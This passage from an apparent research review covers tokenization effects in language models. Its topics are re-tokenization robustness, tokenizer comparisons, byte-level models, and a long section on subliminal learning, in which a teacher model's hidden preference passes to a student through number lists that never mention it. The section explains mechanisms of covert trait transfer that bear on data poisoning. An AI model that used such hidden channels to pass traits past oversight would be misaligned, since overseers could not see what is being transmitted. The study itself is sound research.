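Much of this disagreement disappears after the same correction for guessing that OLMo's HellaSwag score needed. With four options and a canonical accuracy of *c* percent, the corrected drop is

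corrected drop = relative drop × *c* / (*c* − 25)

On Multi-ARC, Llama's accuracy was 72.2% with canonical tokens and its drop with characters was 41.2%. The corrected drop is 41.2% × 72.2 / 47.2 = 63%. Applying the formula to all four multiple-choice tests gives these averages:

| Model and tokens | Short answer | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random | 26% | 23% | 36% |
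| Llama, characters | 45% | 39% | 61% |
| Qwen, random | 16% | 9% | 14% |
| Qwen, characters | 18% | 15% | 24% |
| Gemma, random | 11% | 9% | 14% |
| Gemma, characters | 17% | 23% | 34% |

After the correction, multiple-choice scores fall more than short-answer scores in every row except Qwen with random tokens. Gemma with character-level tokens lost more on multiple choice even without the correction. The correction is approximate because it uses averages over many languages, and a model that doesn't answer with a letter can score below 25%. The short-answer column is also based on only two tests. Still, the data agree with the English results better than the stated conclusion does.

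### Training on varied tokenizations

If models lose accuracy because their training didn't include the other tokenizations, training on them should help. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English questions from ARC and then tested it in all the languages. Some versions of the training data repeated each question with the same canonical tokens. In others, each group of ten copies contained one canonical tokenization, one character-level tokenization and eight in between, which had up to three times the canonical number of tokens.

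| Training data | Canonical | Random | Characters | Drop, random | Drop, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% | 8.5% | 16.0% |
| One canonical copy | 79.2% | 72.3% | 66.3% | 9.0% | 16.5% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% | 9.4% | 16.5% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% | 8.6% | 15.5% |

Accuracy rose by about three points with every kind of prompt, and across languages, even though all the training questions were in English. But most of the gain also appeared with 30 identical copies, so it came from extra training on the questions. Varying the tokens added 0.6 points with canonical prompts and 1.3 with character-level ones.

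The relative drops hardly changed. The method mainly made the model better at ARC, although Ghosh and Jyothi describe it as an effective remedy for sensitivity to tokenization. At best, the varied copies prevented the slight increase in sensitivity that came with repeated canonical copies.

Training models on randomly sampled tokenizations may work better. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) tested this approach, which is related to *StochasTok*. According to Ghosh and Jyothi's summary, the training made models more robust to both random and deliberately harmful re-tokenization without lowering their performance on canonical text. Sampling uniformly from the possible tokenizations made them most robust.

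### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

When re-tokenization lowers a trained model's accuracy, the new tokens may be worse for the task or just unfamiliar to the model. Researchers can separate these explanations by training a model with each tokenizer, so that each model is tested on the kind of tokens it was trained on.

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, trained models with 14 existing tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2. The vocabularies range from 259 entries to more than 256,000. All the models have the same architecture, with about a billion parameters outside the token tables, and were trained for the same number of steps on the same mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text.

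Two otherwise identical models can turn out differently because training starts from random values. To reduce this variation, the team combined all the vocabularies into one list. When several tokenizers shared a string, the team gave it the same starting row of values in every model that used it.

Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but the amount of text differed because a token covers more text in some vocabularies than in others. The model with ByT5's tokenizer, which splits text into bytes, trained on about 100 gigabytes, while the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer trained on 471. Giving every model the same text would have required different numbers of training steps. The team trained four models that way as a check and found that the amount of text affected accuracy on ordinary questions but didn't explain the differences in robustness.

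The test starts from 40 easy questions, such as completing "The capital of France is", in all five languages. There are also small sets of mathematics and science questions. The team picked questions that most of the models answered correctly, and native speakers then wrote variants that change the tokens but leave the question the same:

- Turkish typed on an English keyboard, with "s" for "ş".
- Chinese written in Pinyin, which uses Latin letters.
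- Farsi with or without its optional vowel marks.
- Typing errors, misplaced spaces, and letters from another alphabet that look identical.
- Formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and decorative Unicode letters.

Unlike re-tokenization, these variants change the text itself, so the test measures how well a model handles small changes in spelling or formatting that lead its tokenizer to produce different tokens.

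### Which tokenizers held up best

The table shows the relative drop in accuracy for some of the tokenizers. The last column is the average over all categories, including several not shown here.

| Tokenizer | Optional accents and vowel marks | Typing errors and other noise, outside English | Decorative letters, English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 33% | 18% | 51% | 17% |
| ByT5 | 44% | 18% | 53% | 22% |
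| XGLM | 49% | 22% | 11% | 22% |
| Comma | 43% | 20% | 61% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 19% | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 | 55% | 24% | 59% | 26% |
| Tekken | 47% | 21% | 54% | 27% |

A small error such as a misplaced space can disrupt the tokens. If a user types the Turkish "gün sayısı" ("day count") as "güns ayısı", Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits it into gü·ns·ay·ısı, which breaks up the word for "day". ByT5's tokenizer produces the same bytes for both versions, in a slightly different order.

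TokenMonster did best although its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and comes entirely from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that its consistency helps. Unlike many tokenizers, it treats "hello" the same with and without a leading space. It also looks ahead before choosing a token and limits how many ways the same word can appear. However, its model was less accurate on the original questions. A model that starts closer to chance accuracy has less room to fall, so the relative drop may make TokenMonster look better than it is.

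XGLM has a good average only because its tokenizer converts decorative letters to ordinary ones before splitting the text, which also prevents the model from reproducing them. Without the decorative-letter category, XGLM's average drop would be about 23%, level with Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2.

The tokenizers differ in vocabulary size, algorithm, training text, treatment of special characters and rules for splitting text into chunks. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore don't attribute the results to any single design choice. Standard measures of how well a tokenizer compresses text didn't explain the results either. To find the cause, researchers would have to build tokenizers that differ in one feature at a time and train a model with each.

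Altıntaş and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 models of three sizes. The average drop was 26% with both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22% with 7 billion. They conclude that tokenizer design matters more than size. This is true of TokenMonster, but the drops for the other 13 tokenizers range only from 22% to 27%, so moving from 1 to 7 billion parameters made nearly as much difference as choosing among those 13.

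Token healing and byte-level probability calculations, which repair a bad boundary at the end of a prompt, helped little on this test. The unusual tokens were mostly earlier in the prompt, where those methods leave them unchanged.

### What a string gains from having its own token

While TokSuite compares whole tokenizers, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, isolated a much smaller choice, whether one string has its own entry in the vocabulary. The figure of 17 that Meister cites comes from this study.

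Suppose a tokenizer has an entry for "hello". One could measure how probable the model finds the token "hello" and compare this with "he" followed by "llo". But the model trained only on the first version, so the second would be improbable simply because the tokenizer never produces it. Comparing "hello" with a different string that has no entry doesn't work either, since vocabularies contain the more common strings. The right comparison is with the same model as it would have been if its vocabulary had lacked "hello" from the start:

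effect = log *P*("hello" | trained with the token) − log *P*("hello" | trained without it)

Training a second model for every string would take far too much compute, so Lesci and colleagues used the order in which BPE creates tokens. A vocabulary that stops at 32,000 tokens includes the 32,000th and excludes the one that would have come next, although the two strings are about equally common. Any sudden jump in probability at the cutoff should therefore come from being in the vocabulary. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. The strings just outside the vocabulary take two tokens each, and the model has seen those two tokens together in training.

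The researchers trained their own models, because they had to know which tokens would have come after the cutoff. They fitted the model's average log-probability for each string to

log-probability = *f*(rank) + *ψ* × *W*

where *f* is a smooth function of the string's place in the order, *W* is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for the others, and *ψ* is the size of the jump. They used strings from a window of 5,000 around the cutoff.

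In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings with a vocabulary entry and an estimated −10.60 without one. The difference of 2.88 means that an entry made a string between 17 and 18 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The effect was nearly the same at 340 and 850 million parameters, so it may not keep shrinking in larger models. The experiments covered only English text and models far smaller than commercial ones.

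The effect fell sharply in the first 2,000 training steps, then slowly grew. The growth may be surprising, because a perfect model would give a string the same probability however it was tokenized, and so the effect should fade as a model learns.

This effect differs from the one in re-tokenization. Most of the 30-million-fold drop in Xu and colleagues' example with " processing" must occur because the tokenizer never splits the word that way. Lesci and colleagues measured the effect that remains when the model has learned from the split version.

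The estimate is an average over many strings and applies only to models trained in a certain way, so it can't show whether tokens cause a particular odd behaviour in an existing model, which re-tokenization can test directly.

### Models that read bytes

The most extreme alternative is to train a model on bytes, so that every English letter is separate in training as well as in testing. The obvious test is CUTE, the set of spelling tasks on which Llama did worse when Zheng and colleagues gave it one token per character. *CUTE* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, tested no character-level models because the team knew of none that could follow instructions.

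Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained pairs of models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters. One model in each pair read bytes, and the other used a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Both received about the same amount of text per training step, and both trained on tasks like those in CUTE before the test. The byte models scored between 99.2% and 99.9%, and the others between 69.9% and 80.8%.

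Besides reading bytes, the byte models did about four times as many computations on the same text, and their training included additional techniques. But more computation alone can't explain the gap, because the smallest byte model scored 99.2% while the largest ordinary model scored 80.8%, despite using several times as much computation in training. On 21 general tests, the two largest models differed by less than two points, so the benefit was mostly limited to tasks involving letters.

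CUTE also includes versions of its tasks with random strings in place of words. The ordinary 3-billion-parameter model gave the following percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Spell out | 81.8 | 99.8 |
| Delete a letter | 41.1 | 99.0 |
| Replace a letter | 32.0 | 94.8 |
| Insert a letter | 31.5 | 95.1 |
| Swap two letters | 18.0 | 89.5 |

This model could follow the instructions and edit strings, but it failed when the letters belonged to a word. Tokenizers split random strings into shorter pieces, as Larni and colleagues found, so the letters are easier to identify. The random strings may also have been shorter than the words. But the byte model scored at least 99.8% on all ten tasks, so the words weren't inherently too hard for a model of this size.

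The byte models show that separate letters can help a great deal with spelling tasks when a model has learned to read and write them. Llama's loss on CUTE with character-level tokens therefore doesn't mean that separate letters are unhelpful. Re-tokenization gave Llama separate letters without that training, and Llama still had to answer in its usual tokens.

The effect of a change in training data can easily be mistaken for an effect of switching to bytes. *Bolmo* (2025) converted Olmo 3, a subword model, into a byte-level model, which raised the CUTE score from 56.9% to 78.6%. But the conversion included additional training on data that contained spelling exercises. The original model reached 72.9% when the team trained it further on the same data without changing its tokenizer. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from the additional training.

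Bolmo also saves time by doing most of its computation on groups of bytes that roughly correspond to words. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, tested whether this design makes letters harder to use. They trained models from scratch and then fine-tuned them on CUTE tasks alone. Among their larger, 24-layer models, the one that used bytes throughout scored 97.5% and the one with an ordinary tokenizer scored 46.4%. When CUTE tasks made up only 1% of the additional training, the scores were 55.8% and 33.1%. Three of the models that group bytes then did worse than the one with an ordinary tokenizer.

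In a smaller model with ten of its twelve layers working on groups of bytes, the score was zero even after training on CUTE alone. It rose to 64.0% when attention in those ten layers could reach individual bytes, but only to 1.4% when the feed-forward parts had access to bytes instead. The model therefore has to be able to compare letters in its later layers, as well as receive them separately in the input.

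*From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) reports a smaller difference between a byte-level model that groups its input and an ordinary model with 7.5 billion parameters. The byte-level model spelled 97.3% of words correctly and the ordinary one 91.5%. Both did badly at replacing a letter (12.3% and 7.6%, respectively) and worse at swapping two letters. The ordinary model had evidently learned to spell most words from its tokens, but this helped little when it had to change their letters.

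Some ordinary models may work like byte models in certain languages. Edman and Fraser cite their earlier finding that such models scored close to 100% on spelling tasks in Amharic, although their training data contained almost no Amharic. Tokenizers typically have no merged tokens for its script, so the models receive the text as bytes. A model can therefore edit letters better in a language it handles poorly than in English.

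## A preference passed on through numbers: tokens or a learned trait

Experiments with sums, spelling questions and benchmarks usually tried to explain mistakes, since those tasks have right answers. Tokenization may also explain some of a model's preferences. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's favourite animal by training on lists of numbers the other model wrote, an effect they called subliminal learning. The lists never mention an animal, so one possible explanation is that certain number tokens are linked to the animal's name inside the model.

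### From number lists to a favourite animal

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It has five steps:

1. A system prompt such as "You love owls" gives one copy of the model, the teacher, a favourite animal.
2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers. After 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 it may write 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
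3. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the sentence about owls.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

Whether the student picks up the teacher's preference depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats. When training could change all the weights, the student named the cat in 3% of its answers. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA) at rank 1, it did so in 87%. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to each weight matrix, and the rank limits how many independent directions the correction can have.

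In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded from similar results that the effect depends on LoRA. But with 500,000 lists, Feng and colleagues also got strong transfer when they trained all the weights. The 3% and 87% students were trained on the same numbers in the same tokens, so a failed transfer doesn't show that the preference was missing from the data.

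### The same tokens with a different starting model

According to Feng and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Feng and colleagues tested this by training two students on a million number lists written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the LoRA settings. The Llama 3.1 student did so in only a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

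Qwen's tokenizer gives each digit its own token and Llama's groups up to three, so the different tokens might have weakened the transfer. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) avoided this complication by comparing versions of Pythia, a small open model (160 million parameters), that share a tokenizer but differ in random starting weights, training data order, or both. They trained many students with different settings and counted those that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The controls had trained on numbers from a model with no added preference.

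| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some preference passed between models even when both properties differed, so a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. But transfer was far weaker, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the students became worse at ordinary text. Every model split the numbers into the same tokens, so a shared tokenizer is not enough for strong transfer. An explanation based on tokens is still possible, because each model could have learned different links between numbers and animals.

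### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed such an explanation in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025). They call two tokens entangled if making one more probable also makes the other more probable. On their account, instructing the teacher to love owls raises the probability of "owl" and, slightly, that of entangled numbers such as 087, so these numbers appear more often in the teacher's lists. When the student learns to write them more often, "owl" becomes more probable too.

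They suggest that entanglement arises in the last step of the model, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The score of token *i* is the dot product **w***ᵢ* · **h**, where **h** is the final hidden state and **w***ᵢ* is that token's row in the output table. The simplest way to raise the score of "owl" is to move **h** a small distance *ε* in the direction of its row. The score of every other token then changes as well:

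change in score of token *i* = *ε* (**w***ᵢ* · **w**ₒwl)

A vocabulary has many more tokens than **h** has entries, so the tokens' rows can't all be at right angles to one another. A number whose row points partly in the same direction as the row for "owl" gains a little probability when "owl" does. The dot product of the two rows is symmetric, so training on the number can also raise the probability of "owl".

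Zur and colleagues present four kinds of evidence:

- **Prompting.** They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved the number 23, with no fine-tuning, and the probability of "cat" as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. With 087, "owl" rose from 1% to one of the five most probable answers.
- **Matching animals.** Prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals and subliminal learning for 7. Both worked for the bear, cat and penguin, and both failed for the bull, dog and lion.
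- **Frequencies.** For most animals, the entangled numbers were more common in the lists from that animal's teacher than in those from other teachers.
- **Filtering.** They prevented an owl-loving GPT-4.1 nano from writing any token with a probability below 5%. The success rate of the transfer fell from 60% to about 28%.

The prompting results don't show that the output rows overlap. The number is in the prompt and the animal is in the answer, so any layer could connect them. A space with thousands of dimensions can also hold a great many vectors that are almost at right angles to each other, so a large vocabulary doesn't by itself imply strong entanglement.

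Qwen's tokenizer creates a further difficulty because it splits 23 into "2" and "3", and 087 into three tokens, so neither number has a single row that could overlap with an animal's. The same digit tokens occur in hundreds of other numbers, so any link between 23 and cats in this model must involve the combination of digits, which the model has to assemble first. Entanglement between single tokens is a more natural explanation for models such as Llama 3.1, where each of these numbers is one token.

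The match between animals is also weaker evidence than it first seemed, because Feng and colleagues later transferred a preference for dogs in the same Qwen model by adjusting the training. The filter removes every improbable token, whether or not it is linked to owls. Zur and colleagues conclude that improbable tokens contribute to the effect but do not fully explain it.

### Transfer without the entangled numbers

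Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis by removing the entangled tokens. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the student still acquired the preference when it trained only on tokens that weren't entangled with the animal. This is the strongest evidence against entanglement as a necessary cause, although it depends on having identified all the entangled tokens.

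As Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Schrodi and colleagues also found that transfer doesn't require the teacher to choose its tokens at random. Nief and colleagues likewise found that a preference for cats passed on best when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, so that no improbable numbers could enter the lists by chance. For eagles, however, more randomness helped.

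Schrodi and colleagues instead traced most of the effect to divergence tokens, which occur at the few places in a list where teachers with different favourite animals would write different tokens. After 654, 823, for instance, a cat-loving teacher might continue with 5 and an owl-loving one with 7. In the main test, as Nief and colleagues summarise it, the transfer disappeared when the researchers left these positions out of the training. The signal is still in particular tokens, but a 5 needn't have any fixed connection with cats. It may matter only because of the numbers before it.

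Tang and colleagues describe two earlier tests in which researchers shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's lists. This sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. Shuffling keeps every number but breaks up the sequences, so the drop suggests that entangled numbers don't work simply by being more frequent.

Tang and colleagues got a different result in smaller models. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing each number independently at those frequencies. In three versions of Pythia, with four preferences, the artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. In four OLMo models with a billion parameters, they kept only 5% to 36% for a preference for elephants. Number frequencies can carry much of a preference in some models, while in others most of it depends on the sequence. These were base models, and the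 earlier tests used larger chat models, so size and training could both contribute to the difference.

### What else predicts the transfer

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on links between particular tokens. They calculate the average effect of the teacher's system prompt on its hidden states:

**v** = average **h** with "You love cats" − average **h** with a neutral prompt

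Adding **v** to the hidden states of an ordinary model makes the model favour cats, so **v** is called a steering vector. Blank and colleagues found that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's hidden states in nearly the same direction. When they removed **v** from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the students acquired almost none of the preference. When they cancelled the shift in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared.

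On this account, the vector makes the model favour cats and also changes which numbers it writes, in ways unrelated to cats. A student that learns the vector to predict the numbers also acquires the preference. A different model represents cats with a different vector, which would explain why transfer between models is weak.

The account also predicts that a preference will transfer if its vector can steer the model. Across 16 animals in Qwen, steering and transfer had a correlation of 0.75. Both failed for four animals, including rabbits and frogs. But Feng and colleagues later got strong transfer for rabbits and frogs in the same model, with rank-1 LoRA and a higher learning rate, so the correlation partly reflected the original training settings. In Pythia, Tang and colleagues found that steering no longer predicted transfer once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's own preference.

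Hadley and Gultepe disagree with part of the account. They trained some students on numbers from teachers with a steering vector and others on numbers from teachers with a system prompt. Both groups of students acquired the preference, but only the students of steered teachers learned something that resembled a steering vector. The process may differ between models, since Hadley and Gultepe used Llama 3.1 and an older Gemma model, while Blank and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3.

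Another experiment by Hadley and Gultepe suggests that the links between animals and numbers are accidental. A teacher that prefers cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If such associations carried the preference, random noise in the model's weights should weaken the transfer. They added the same noise to the teacher and the student, and the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The entanglement hypothesis would predict accidental links, but the noise affected many parts of the model, so the result doesn't show that the links are in the output table.

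### How general the preference is

A student may answer "cat" to one question without having learned much about cats. Feng and colleagues therefore also gave their students everyday requests, such as "Tell me a short story", and counted how often the animal appeared. The preference showed up in these replies too. Some students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but mentioned the right animal in their other replies.

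The preference can still depend on the surrounding text. Nief and colleagues trained a student on a cat-loving teacher's numbers with Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". With that prompt, the student named the cat in 39.0% of its answers, compared with 9.5% before training. The rate was 2.6% with an empty system prompt and 1.0% with one that called the model ChatGPT. When they switched on the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect remained. Feng and colleagues used the default prompt in all their tests, so their results don't show that the preference survives without it.

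More complex traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) used a trained steering vector to give the teacher a bias that takes several words to express, and the student acquired it. Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment in which the teacher answers in French whenever a question contains a woman's name. Students learned this rule from the teacher's probabilities for each token in number lists. These probabilities contain more information than the lists alone. A link between one number and one animal's name can't easily explain such a rule.

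### Writing the same numbers in different tokens

The most direct test of a token-level explanation would keep the teacher's numbers and change only how the tokenizer splits them. No published experiment seems to do this in the student's training data. The nearest is *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, an undated student poster by Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues, which uses prompts instead of training. Telling a model that it loved a certain number raised the probability of the linked animal from 1% to 93%. The same number raised it to 75% when written in Roman numerals, 71% in Chinese and 34% in Thai.

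These forms use entirely different tokens, so much of the link in this example must be to the number itself rather than its usual digits. The lower figure for Thai could mean that the digits also matter, or that the model reads Thai numbers less well. The poster reports that the effect only sometimes persists after such a change, and a prompt may work differently from fine-tuning.

Existing results allow a rough comparison. Preferences transfer strongly in Qwen, which splits 654 into three tokens. Hadley and Gultepe's Llama students, which receive it as one token, named the target animal in almost 100% of their answers after training with prompted teachers. Nief and colleagues found hardly any transfer in the same Llama model, which again shows how much the training settings matter. Since transfer can be strong in both Qwen and Llama, subliminal learning doesn't require one particular way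 of splitting numbers into tokens, but each model could still rely on the tokens it normally receives.

A researcher could test this in Llama by training one student on the teacher's lists in their usual tokens and another on the same lists with every digit as a separate token. The split version contains the same information, because the probability of a number is the product of the probabilities of its digits:

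*P*(654) = *P*(6) × *P*(5 | 6) × *P*(4 | 65)

If only the student with the usual tokens picked up the preference, this would be good evidence of a token artefact. The researcher would first have to tune the learning rate for each student and check that both had learned the numbers about equally well. Each would also need control students, trained on numbers tokenized in the same way but produced by a teacher with no preference. If both students picked up the preference equally well, links to whole-number tokens couldn't be essential to passing it on.

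Evidence for a learned trait must come from the student's behaviour after training. The preference should appear in stories as well as direct answers, under different system prompts, and when the researcher rewords or re-tokenizes the question. By this standard, Feng and colleagues' students learned something more general than a fixed answer, while Nief and colleagues' student shows its preference only in a familiar context.

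A token artefact and a learned trait can both be present. Accidental links between tokens could pass on a preference that the student then shows in many situations. A preference that arose in some other way could still depend on certain tokens in the prompt, just as a trained refusal can depend on how a request is tokenized.

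## How to design a tokenization control and read its result

A behaviour can disappear after re-tokenization because the model can no longer process the prompt correctly, or persist because the re-tokenization did not change the important tokens. To guard against both problems, an experimenter has to plan the comparisons before running the test.

In an invented example, a travel assistant recommends one of four equally good hotels, each with a three-digit code. Hotel 417 is always among the four, and the assistant picks it 62% of the time instead of the expected 25%. The tokenizer has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, so "417" is a single token, and the experimenter suspects that this token causes the preference.

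### Planning the comparison

1. Name the suspected feature and predict what will happen without it. Here, the assistant should pick 417 less often when the code arrives in pieces.
2. Change only that feature. The experimenter supplies the token IDs directly and splits all four codes, so that 417 doesn't stand out.
3. Write matched items on which the change should make no difference. These can use the same hotels but have a right answer, such as which one has a pool. The answer should be 417 in only a quarter of them, or a bias towards 417 would raise the score.
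4. Try several tokenizations of each item. The vocabulary also allows 41·7, 4·17 and 4·1·7, and one of these may disrupt the model more than the others.
5. Check that the model still understands the text. Besides the matched items, the experimenter can ask it to repeat the codes.
6. Re-tokenize something else. If splitting the words around the codes also removes the preference, the token "417" isn't specifically responsible.

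The prediction has to come first because re-tokenization nearly always changes something. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) predict the direction of most of the changes they test and don't accept a change in the opposite direction as support. They study whether models rely on familiar words in logic puzzles. GPT-4 and Claude did worse on a well-known puzzle about racing twenty-five horses when the researchers replaced the horses with other animals. Their term "token bias" therefore refers to words, and their replacements change the text as well as the tokens. A test of the tokens alone would keep the word "horses" and split it into smaller tokens.

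Matched items follow a more general rule for testing models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, recommends separately measuring any ability a task requires besides the one being tested. For example, more than a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular output format, and a model can know the answer but fail to format it correctly.

The matched items should closely resemble the main ones, because unfamiliar tokens lower performance more on some tasks than on others. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, random tokenization lowered OLMo's accuracy by 4.0 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 37.4 points on ARC-Challenge. A researcher who used only BoolQ as the matched test would have concluded that OLMo handled the new tokens almost as well as the old ones.

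*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures whether fine-tuning has changed a model's tendencies, and two of its checks are also useful here. A null test compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, which shows how large a difference can arise by chance. A positive control makes a change that should have an effect, which shows whether the method can detect one.

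For re-tokenization, the null test is to run the canonical prompts twice. The positive control could be long addition with regrouped digits, if the model's accuracy depends on the grouping. Without a positive control, finding no effect might only mean that the software had joined the tokens back into text and re-encoded it before the model received it.

### The excess effect

Let T be the rate of the odd behaviour and M the success rate on matched items, with c for canonical and r for re-tokenized input. The excess effect is

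(T_c − T_r) − (M_c − M_r)

The first bracket is the fall in the behaviour and the second is the fall in general performance. The difference is the part of the fall that a general loss of performance doesn't explain. Here are invented results for two versions of the travel assistant:

| Invented figures | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| T_c: picks 417, canonical | 62% | 62% |
| T_r: picks 417, re-tokenized | 27% | 60% |
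| M_c: correct on matched items, canonical | 96% | 96% |
| M_r: correct on matched items, re-tokenized | 93% | 95% |
| Excess effect | 32 points | 1 point |

For assistant A, the calculation is (62 − 27) − (96 − 93) = 32. The preference has fallen almost to the 25% expected by chance, while the assistant still answers nearly all the matched questions correctly. For assistant B, it is (62 − 60) − (96 − 95) = 1, and the preference persists.

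An excess effect of zero can occur even when the behaviour disappears. If assistant A had got only 61% of the re-tokenized matched items right, the excess effect would be (62 − 27) − (96 − 61) = 0. The preference would have vanished along with much of the assistant's ability to answer, and the experiment would be inconclusive. Claiming that the behaviour persisted therefore requires T_r itself to stay close to T_c.

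The formula also assumes that a loss of understanding lowers both rates by the same number of percentage points. Suppose re-tokenization halves both rates, from 40% to 20% for the behaviour and from 80% to 40% for the matched items. The excess effect is then −20 points, although both rates fell in the same proportion. Matched items with a starting rate similar to the behaviour's avoid this problem. Otherwise, the experimenter can compare the fraction of each rate that remains, T_r/T_c and M_r/M_c.

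If the odd behaviour is a mistake, the second bracket needs the opposite sign. A confused model expresses a preference less often but makes more mistakes, so the formula becomes (T_c − T_r) + (M_c − M_r).

Singh and Strouse's test of GPT-3.5 on addition problems is an example. The main items are the 400 problems with longer answers, and the matched items are the other 900. With the digits grouped from the left, the model got 91.75% of the main items and about 6% of the matched items wrong. With the digits grouped from the right, it made only 25 errors in all 1,300 problems. The excess effect was between 79 and 88 percentage points, depending on how many of those 25 errors were on main items.

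### Paired tests

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with any uncertainty estimate or statistical test. For re-tokenization, the natural test is a paired one, because every question appears in both forms. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing when two models answer the same questions. The method takes the difference *d* between the two results on each question and estimates the standard error of the average difference over *n* questions as

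SE = √(Var(*d*) / *n*)

Pairing removes much of the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. In Miller's example, where the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance by a third. The gain may be larger for re-tokenization, since the same model answers the same question twice.

Suppose each assistant answered 400 questions once in each form, with these invented counts:

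| Picks 417 | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| In both forms | 88 | 220 |
| Only with canonical tokens | 160 | 28 |
| Only when re-tokenized | 20 | 20 |
| In neither form | 132 | 132 |

Jiang and colleagues use McNemar's test for data like these. It considers only the questions on which the result changed. If re-tokenization had no overall effect, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. For assistant A the test gives

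*z* = (160 − 20) / √(160 + 20) ≈ 10.4

A *z* value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. For assistant B, *z* is only about 1.2. When ten or fewer results change, Jiang and colleagues calculate the probability exactly from the binomial distribution. They also correct for the number of tests when they examine several models, because some tests will be significant by chance.

The null hypothesis in this test allows for random variation in the model's answers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises studies that in effect compare a model with perfect behaviour. Models sometimes give odd answers by chance, so a few odd answers are not evidence of a systematic effect.

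### A margin for persistence

Assistant B's result isn't significant, but that alone doesn't show that its preference persisted, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The experimenter has to decide in advance how large a fall would still count as persistence, then check whether the data rule out a larger fall.

Suppose the margin is 10 points. If the token "417" caused the whole preference, splitting it should lower the rate from 62% to 25%, a fall of 37 points. A fall of less than 10 points would mean the single token accounts for at most about a quarter of the preference.

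The observed fall for assistant B is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 5.4. The whole interval is inside the margin, so the claim of persistence holds. With only 40 questions, of which three changed in one direction and two in the other, the interval would run from about −9 to 14. That result isn't significant either, but its interval includes a substantial fall. An experimenter who set the margin after seeing the data could always choose one wide enough to contain the interval.

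### Several tokenizations of one question

If 400 questions each appear in three non-canonical forms, the experiment produces 1,200 answers but has only 400 independent questions. Treating the answers as independent makes the result look more precise than it is. Miller found that on DROP, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence.

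One solution is to average the results for each question before calculating the standard error. Kaplan, who asks each question in six wordings, instead samples questions at random, keeping all the wordings of each question together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a statistical model that gives the same results as Miller's paired method for two conditions and can also handle three or more. An experimenter could adapt it to compare canonical, random and character-level tokens in one analysis.

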